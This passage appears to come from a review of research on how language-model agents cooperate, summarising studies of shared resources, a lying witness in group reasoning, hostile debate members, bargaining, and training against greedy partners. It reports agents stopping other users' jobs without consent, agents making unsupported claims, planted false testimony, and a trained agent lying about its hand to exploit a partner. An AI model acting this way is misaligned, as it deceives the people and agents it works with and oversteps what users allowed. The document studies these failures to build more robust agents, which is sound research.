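More recent models also have trouble when their users' interests conflict, even if nobody is hostile. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that serves all users with teams in which each user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in each team could exchange messages.

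| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group booking or food order, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

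In the computing task, some of the failures look selfish but often helped the rest of the group. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in episodes with such interference.

Other failures were due to timing. The assistant that placed the group order was sent the user's request in 94–99% of episodes, but the message reached its working context before it ordered in only 47–67%. When the message arrived in time, the assistant honoured the request 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% otherwise. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the assistant had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured 73% of the requests with the check and 46% when rerun without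 it, while Sonnet 5 teams honoured 62% and 30%.

A user whose side dish never arrived might well suspect the other assistant of ignoring the request. An agent that stopped cooperating after one such result would usually be punishing a partner that had not read the message. The assistants also gave one another reasons for distrust. Paliskara and colleagues used a Claude model as a judge, and it flagged at least one claim about a person that the speaker's information didn't support in more than half of the Claude teams' episodes. They had not checked the model's judgements against human ones.

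A single coordinator avoids these problems only while users are honest with it. If users know that it ranks jobs by urgency, a selfish user has a reason to exaggerate.

### A false witness

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests how one liar can affect a group. Five copies of the same model each see part of a story in which characters move an object, and the group has to work out where it ends up. No agent sees every move, but together they have enough information to find the answer. Two agents see the last move, and in the hostile version, one of them tries to lead the group to a wrong location.

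The agents exchange testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote. Yan and colleagues ran 120 stories with each of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. A majority of the agents, not counting the potential liar, chose the correct location in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest and in 14.2% when one witness lied. Grok-4.5 did best with honest witnesses and worst with a liar, so its skill at combining evidence did not protect it from false testimony.

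In many of the StarCraft experiments, it was unclear whether a traitor did more harm than an absent teammate would have. Yan and colleagues made that comparison using GPT-5.5. The other four agents found the right answer in 93 of 120 stories (78%) when the witness left without testifying, but in only about 31% when the witness gave false testimony before leaving. The group could manage without this witness, so the damage came almost entirely from the lie, which honest agents kept repeating after the liar had gone.

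Whether the honest agents reasoned badly is less clear. In one story, Lucas moves a turnip to the green pantry, and Hannah, who also saw this, falsely adds that the turnip was later moved back to the green bottle. Lucas's report doesn't contradict Hannah's, because he could have left before the supposed last move. The group should believe Hannah if everyone is honest, but it can't be sure where the turnip is if someone might be lying. Invented moves like this one did more damage than the other two kinds of lie in the study.

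The drop to 14.2% therefore overstates the agents' mistakes, since nobody could have reliably recovered the truth in some of these stories. The agents could, however, have admitted that they didn't know. Yan and colleagues got closer to this by adding three observers who had no evidence of their own. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer.

### Hostile members of a debate

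An agent can check a mathematical claim for itself, which should make the agent harder to mislead. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three models answer difficult maths problems, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. The researchers started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, then replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, which either tried to answer correctly or argued confidently for a wrong answer.

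| Third member | Honest members' final accuracy | Share of first-round changes that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 42% | 89% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 35% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 22% | 90% |

Suppose a developer can add gpt-oss-120b but fears that an attacker controls it with probability q. Judged by accuracy, adding it is worthwhile if

0.71(1 − q) + 0.22q > 0.42, or q < 59%.

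Nilayam and colleagues calculate the break-even point from the last column instead, which gives about 98%. That measure makes a hostile member look almost harmless, because nearly all of the Llamas' changes were already for the worse. A developer relying on it would accept a newcomer that was hostile nine times out of ten. Even 59% may be too high, since the honest newcomer's own correct answers seem to count towards the 71%.

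Including a different kind of model can also protect a group that already has a hostile member. In Llama panels with one hostile member, at least one honest member abandoned the right answer in 31% of the problems where the honest members had started with it. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llamas, this fell to 6%. The same swap helped GPT-4.1 panels, though less. The honest members counted after the swap include gpt-oss-120b itself, so part of the improvement may come from counting a stronger model.

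False claims can also enter a debate when no agent is lying. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies debates in which some well-meaning agents have read a false passage, and warns that agents may check one another's conclusions without checking the reasons behind them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to average their members' opinions, which made them more robust to hostile members but also diluted the advice of experts.

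### Bargaining with private information

Language models do not yet seem to be very effective bargainers. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), pairs of models haggle over goods such as a kilogram of rice, and each may know something the other doesn't. The paper measures both honesty and credulity, and finds that the models don't exploit private information as game theory would predict. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiators what the other side wanted. The negotiators described these preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result.

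A credulous agent may therefore do reasonably well against today's untrained bargainers because they do little to exploit its credulity, but further training can lead them to exploit it more.

### Training with selfish partners

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest parallel to the Melting Pot comparison of selfish and prosocial agents. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins more, so the players have to tell each other their hands to find out. Each then claims some number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their claims.

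Honest players average 50 points each when the one who values the coins more takes all ten. A player who always claims all ten coins gets at least five of them, and so averages at least (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points, the game's maximin value, whatever the partner does.

Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B in three ways and paired the resulting agents. The greedy partner in the last two columns was trained on its own reward.

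| Training | With a copy | With a greedy partner | Greedy partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did almost perfectly with each other, but with a greedy partner they earned 10 points less than they could have guaranteed themselves. Whatever the model had learned about greed from human writing didn't prevent this. The failure of shared-reward training therefore carries over to at least one language model.

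Advantage Alignment rewards an agent for treating its partner well only when earlier rounds have gone well for the agent. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than expected. Let A¹ₜ and A²ₜ be the agent's and the partner's advantages from the agent's move in round t. The method replaces A¹ₜ in the training update with

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ,

where the sum covers earlier rounds k, β sets the strength of the effect and γ gives recent rounds more weight.

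For example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 1, suppose a generous move loses the agent 1 point and gains the partner 2. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 3, the move counts as −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and training makes it more likely. If they add up to −3, it counts as −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent needs the partner's rewards for this calculation only during training.

The resulting agents resembled tit-for-tat players. They mostly cooperated with copies of themselves and came within 1.3 points of the maximin value with a greedy partner. They also took some advantage of agents trained on the summed reward, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

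Piche and colleagues then froze several agents and trained a new Qwen agent against each. The new agent found no way to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate with them. The agent trained against gpt-oss-120b, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to take a growing share of the points. It sometimes claimed that its losing hand had won, and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, accepted this even when both hands were known and it could have checked the claim against the game's simple rules.

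These results have several limits. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down during training. The trained agents in the table were all versions of one Qwen model, so their scores don't show how they would do with unfamiliar models. The greedy partners were selfish, not hostile. The stakes stay about the same from round to round, so a liar has little reason to build trust before a big betrayal.

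### What coordination research can contribute

Developers of language-model agents can borrow the testing methods of coordination research directly. The Concordia contest already used held-out partners, and *CoopEval* ran a full cross-play table. Such a table is most useful with models from different companies and agents from separate training runs. Chirra and colleagues caution that agreement between runs of one method is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

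Training with varied partners also helps. Piche and colleagues sometimes paired an agent with older versions of itself. In a version of the coin game with several kinds of item and no messages, removing these partners lowered average scores from 111 to 83, about what greedy players get. A language model could add more variety by inventing partners, as in *PopGen*, which beat rival methods in all four environments tested. *PopGen*'s partners are meant for cooperative games, but a developer could ask the model for one that exaggerates or breaks promises.

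Coordination training does not teach agents when to withhold trust. The coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested improved their policies using only self-play, where the partner never had a reason to mislead them. Adding more conventions would not have given the partner such a reason. An agent can learn when to doubt a partner only if some of its training partners gain by deceiving it, the deception is eventually revealed, and the agent has a better option than trusting them.

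Trust-and-Split meets these conditions, because the game reveals both hands after each round and a suspicious player can claim all ten coins. In the turnip story, nobody opens the pantry, so the agents can't learn during the game that Hannah lied. Many real tasks are more like the turnip story. For example, a purchasing agent may accept a false assurance about a product, and the customer may discover the fault weeks later, when the agent has no record of the conversation.

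Training with too many liars could also make an agent suspicious of everyone. The assistants in *Worse Together* missed messages and made unsupported claims, apparently without meaning to harm one another, and an agent that treated every such error as deceit could hardly work with them. Test partners should therefore include honest agents that make mistakes as well as selfish and hostile ones, with a separate score for each. They should also come from model families that the agent didn't train with. Evidence from such tests is still scarce. *CoopEval* mixes model families but doesn't train the models, and Piche and colleagues train against selfish partners only within a single family.
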